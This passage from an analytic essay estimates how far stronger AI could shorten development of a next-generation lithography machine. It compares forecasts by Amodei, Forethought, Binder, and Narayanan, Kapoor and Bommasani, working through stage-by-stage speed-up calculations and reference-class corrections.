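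EUV also had an early delay, with 11 years passing between Kinoshita's talk to a sceptical audience and the start of ASML's programme. Strong AI might have worked out sooner that the idea was practical, but someone would still have had to believe it and pay for the machine.

However, making discoveries ten times as often does not mean finishing each project in a tenth of the time. Amodei expects many of the discoveries to be independent, so AI systems could work on hundreds at once, but the makers of the next lithography machine have to complete one long chain of dependent steps. He acknowledges that experiments and hardware designs take time, and that engineers must repeat them some "irreducible" number of times to learn what they cannot deduce, so he is very sceptical that AI could produce 100 years of progress in one year.

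In terms of the build-test formula, stronger AI would shorten research and design, reduce the number of loops to some minimum and cut the analysis time in each. Suppose that the invented programme's three years of prototype and integration consist of six loops of six months. AI makes research and design ten times as fast and gets by with three loops of four months. With qualification unchanged, the programme takes

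$$\frac{3.5}{10} + \frac{3 \times 4}{12} + 1.5 = 2.85 \text{ years}$$

That is a speed-up of 2.8, twice what the drug record gives. More than half of the remaining time is qualification.

Amodei thinks that the whole drug approval process could shrink too, to about a year. Trials are long partly because most drugs work only slightly, and a more effective drug needs less evidence. He also hopes that better laboratory models, or even simulations, will reduce the need for repeated trials. He says regulators arguably should have approved the COVID-19 vaccines in about two months, but this is harder to accept, because Pfizer's main trial began more than two months after both the vaccine's design and the first injection.

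The argument about effect size applies only partly to chip machines. An afternoon of printing would be enough to show that a lens is much better, but a chipmaker also needs to know how often the machine breaks down, which can't be judged from the improved image.

### An industrial explosion

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, expects rapid progress outside biology as well. Its paper *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI able to replace human researchers would drive a century of technological progress in a decade. Its *When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill, describes three phases for physical industry: AI first directs human workers, then fully automated factories build more of themselves, and eventually machines assemble products atom by atom.

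AI-directed labour is the phase most relevant to the next lithography machine. AI could tell each of the 250 engineers assembling a High-NA machine what to do next, check the work and trace mistakes. It could help suppliers that lack experienced staff in the same way. If machines ever build products atom by atom, chipmakers may no longer need lithography, so its record would be of little use for predicting development in that period.

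Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, makes a more concrete calculation using US government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another. He assumes that robots and AI do all the work. People now consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces rather than investing it, partly because a new factory would have nobody to staff it. An automated economy could build its own workers and reinvest much more. Binder finds that physical output could double roughly every year, or in well under two years if construction takes as long as usual. In an interview with Forethought, he said this result holds even under heavy regulation.

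Binder deliberately assumes no new technology, so the doubling he describes comes from building more copies of existing machines. More copies would increase computing power even without the next lithography machine, but they would not by themselves speed up its development. He also expects machine tools to be scarce at first and says that total production would take several years to double.

More copies could help developers indirectly, because they would have more parts to build prototypes from and more machines to test. For instance, a chipmaker might want 95% confidence that a machine runs for at least *M* hours between failures on average. If failures arrive at a constant rate and *n* machines run without one, the test needs about

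$$t = \frac{3M}{n}$$

hours. For an average of 1,000 hours, one machine has to run for 125 days, but ten machines need only 12.5. Ten machines can't reveal in 12.5 days a part that wears out after a year, however, and ten polishing machines don't finish the first mirror any sooner than one. If plentiful machines and workers halved the prototype and qualification stages of the invented programme and changed nothing else, it would take 6.5 years, a speed-up of 1.2.

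### Speed limits outside the AI

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect slower change. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they argued in April 2025 that AI will transform the economy over decades, because each step from inventing an AI method to using it widely has its own speed limit. In a set of slides, Narayanan cites self-driving cars, which took decades because they had to learn from real use. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* adds that many of the limits lie outside AI systems, so they would still apply if AI learned to improve itself.

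One of those limits is unpublished knowledge. *Lab vs. Life* repeats Narayanan and Kapoor's point that companies keep valuable knowledge secret and leave much of the rest unwritten. This applies well to lithography, where an experienced optician at Zeiss knows things about polishing a mirror that an AI system cannot learn from papers. The system could learn them by watching the work, if Zeiss allowed it, but only as fast as the mirrors are polished.

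Their argument about slow adoption applies less well to chip equipment, because it is mainly about an economy with millions of users, some of them very cautious. A new lithography machine needs one toolmaker, its suppliers and a few large customers. In a conversation with Narayanan, Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI forecasting, similarly distinguishes the time until the most conservative sectors adopt AI from the time until it first has explosive effects somewhere. Toolmakers and chipmakers already use AI enthusiastically, so adoption should delay them less than testing does.

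In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan also says that "truly convincing simulations", or strong transfer of skills from games to open-ended tasks, would count against his thesis. He and Cotra were discussing how AI learns, but the same test suits machine development. If engineers could trust a simulated lithography machine to show the faults of a real one, they could run most build-test loops on a computer. Lam's simulator was a long way from that in 2023, when it was only qualitatively right about a single hole.

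Narayanan and Kapoor's latest position allows for faster progress than their earlier one. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI a transformative technology whose abilities will keep improving quickly. They still expect human and organisational change to set the pace. But they criticise people who end their analysis at a bottleneck, such as slow clinical trials, without asking whether computer-based testing or reformed regulators could make drug testing faster.

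Kapoor and colleagues cite Amodei's essay as an example of technological determinism, the view that superintelligence will overcome such obstacles. That is slightly unfair, since he lists five kinds of limit and agrees that some projects may have a minimum duration. He and Kapoor's group mainly disagree about how soon intelligence will get around those limits. Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Designing a bracket for a known load has a checkable answer. Working out why a machine drifts out of focus every few weeks is closer to an open-ended task, and integration is full of such problems.

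The table below applies each view to the invented programme. None of these writers gives figures for chip equipment, so the speed-ups only illustrate their reasoning. The last row uses the drug pattern and also halves qualification time.

| View | Stages that get shorter | Means | New total, years | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Research, design, prototype, integration | Better ideas, with fewer and shorter loops | 2.9 | 2.8 |
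| Binder | Prototype, qualification | More workers, parts and test machines | 6.5 | 1.2 |
| Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan | Research and design, then qualification | Better tools, then reformed testing | 4.9 | 1.6 |

Combining Amodei's faster engineering with half the usual qualification time would give a programme of 2.1 years, a speed-up of 3.8. This would require much stronger AI than any used in the projects on record, and customers willing to change how they test. No hardware industry has yet shown both on the same project.

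### One reference class or several

A forecaster can use the whole record of the most similar industry, or use the record of whichever industry is most similar at each stage. Mixing by stage makes better use of the feature table. Drug companies know a lot about fast design but nothing about integrating 100,000 parts. Aircraft makers know about integration but have little experience of letting software choose experiments. Mixing also makes it easier to account for stronger AI, because the forecaster can raise the speed-up for design without assuming that parts will arrive sooner.

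The danger is that it encourages picking the best figure for every stage. Taking sixfold research from the laboratories, threefold design from the drug companies, a twofold prototype from the T-7A and 1.6-fold integration from the Falcon 9, with qualification unchanged, gives

$$\frac{2}{6} + \frac{1.5}{3} + \frac{1.5}{2} + \frac{1.5}{1.6} + 1.5 = 4.0 \text{ years}$$

This is a speed-up of 2.0, well above what any single record gives. Another forecaster might think that research on a new machine is more like drug discovery than a search for the best recipe, and that integrating it is more like the T-7A's troubled testing than the Falcon 9's. Research would then be three times as fast and integration no faster, for a total of 4.9 years and a speed-up of 1.6. Both forecasters use real records, but their results differ because they disagree about which records research and integration most resemble.

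Whole projects also include delays that don't clearly belong to any stage. For example, 25 months passed between two trials of rentosertib, and Boeing reached its first flight early, but with a jet that differed substantially from the one it had to qualify. A forecaster who adds up separately measured stages can easily miss both problems. The main reason to use one class of finished projects is that their records already include such problems. But very few finished projects are close enough to lithography, and none of those used AI as strong as today's.

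The correction that Kahneman and Tversky proposed allows a compromise between the two approaches. Suppose that the average speed-up of whole programmes is 1.3, roughly what the T-7A, rentosertib and Kendall's estimate suggest, and that the correlation ρ between such stage-by-stage estimates and outcomes is 0.4. The two mixed estimates then become

$$1.3 + 0.4 \times (2.0 - 1.3) = 1.6 \qquad\qquad 1.3 + 0.4 \times (1.6 - 1.3) = 1.4$$

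so the eight-year programme takes between about five and 5.6 years. The correction halves the gap between the two forecasters. It also pulls both towards projects that used older AI, so anyone convinced by Amodei's argument should use a higher starting average as well as higher stage speed-ups.

Nobody has measured ρ for forecasts of this kind. ASML's history suggests that ρ is higher for upgrades, because Benschop's forecast for the first EUV machines was 13 years too early, while the first High-NA machine shipped on schedule. But the High-NA forecast was much easier, since ASML made it only a year or two before delivery.
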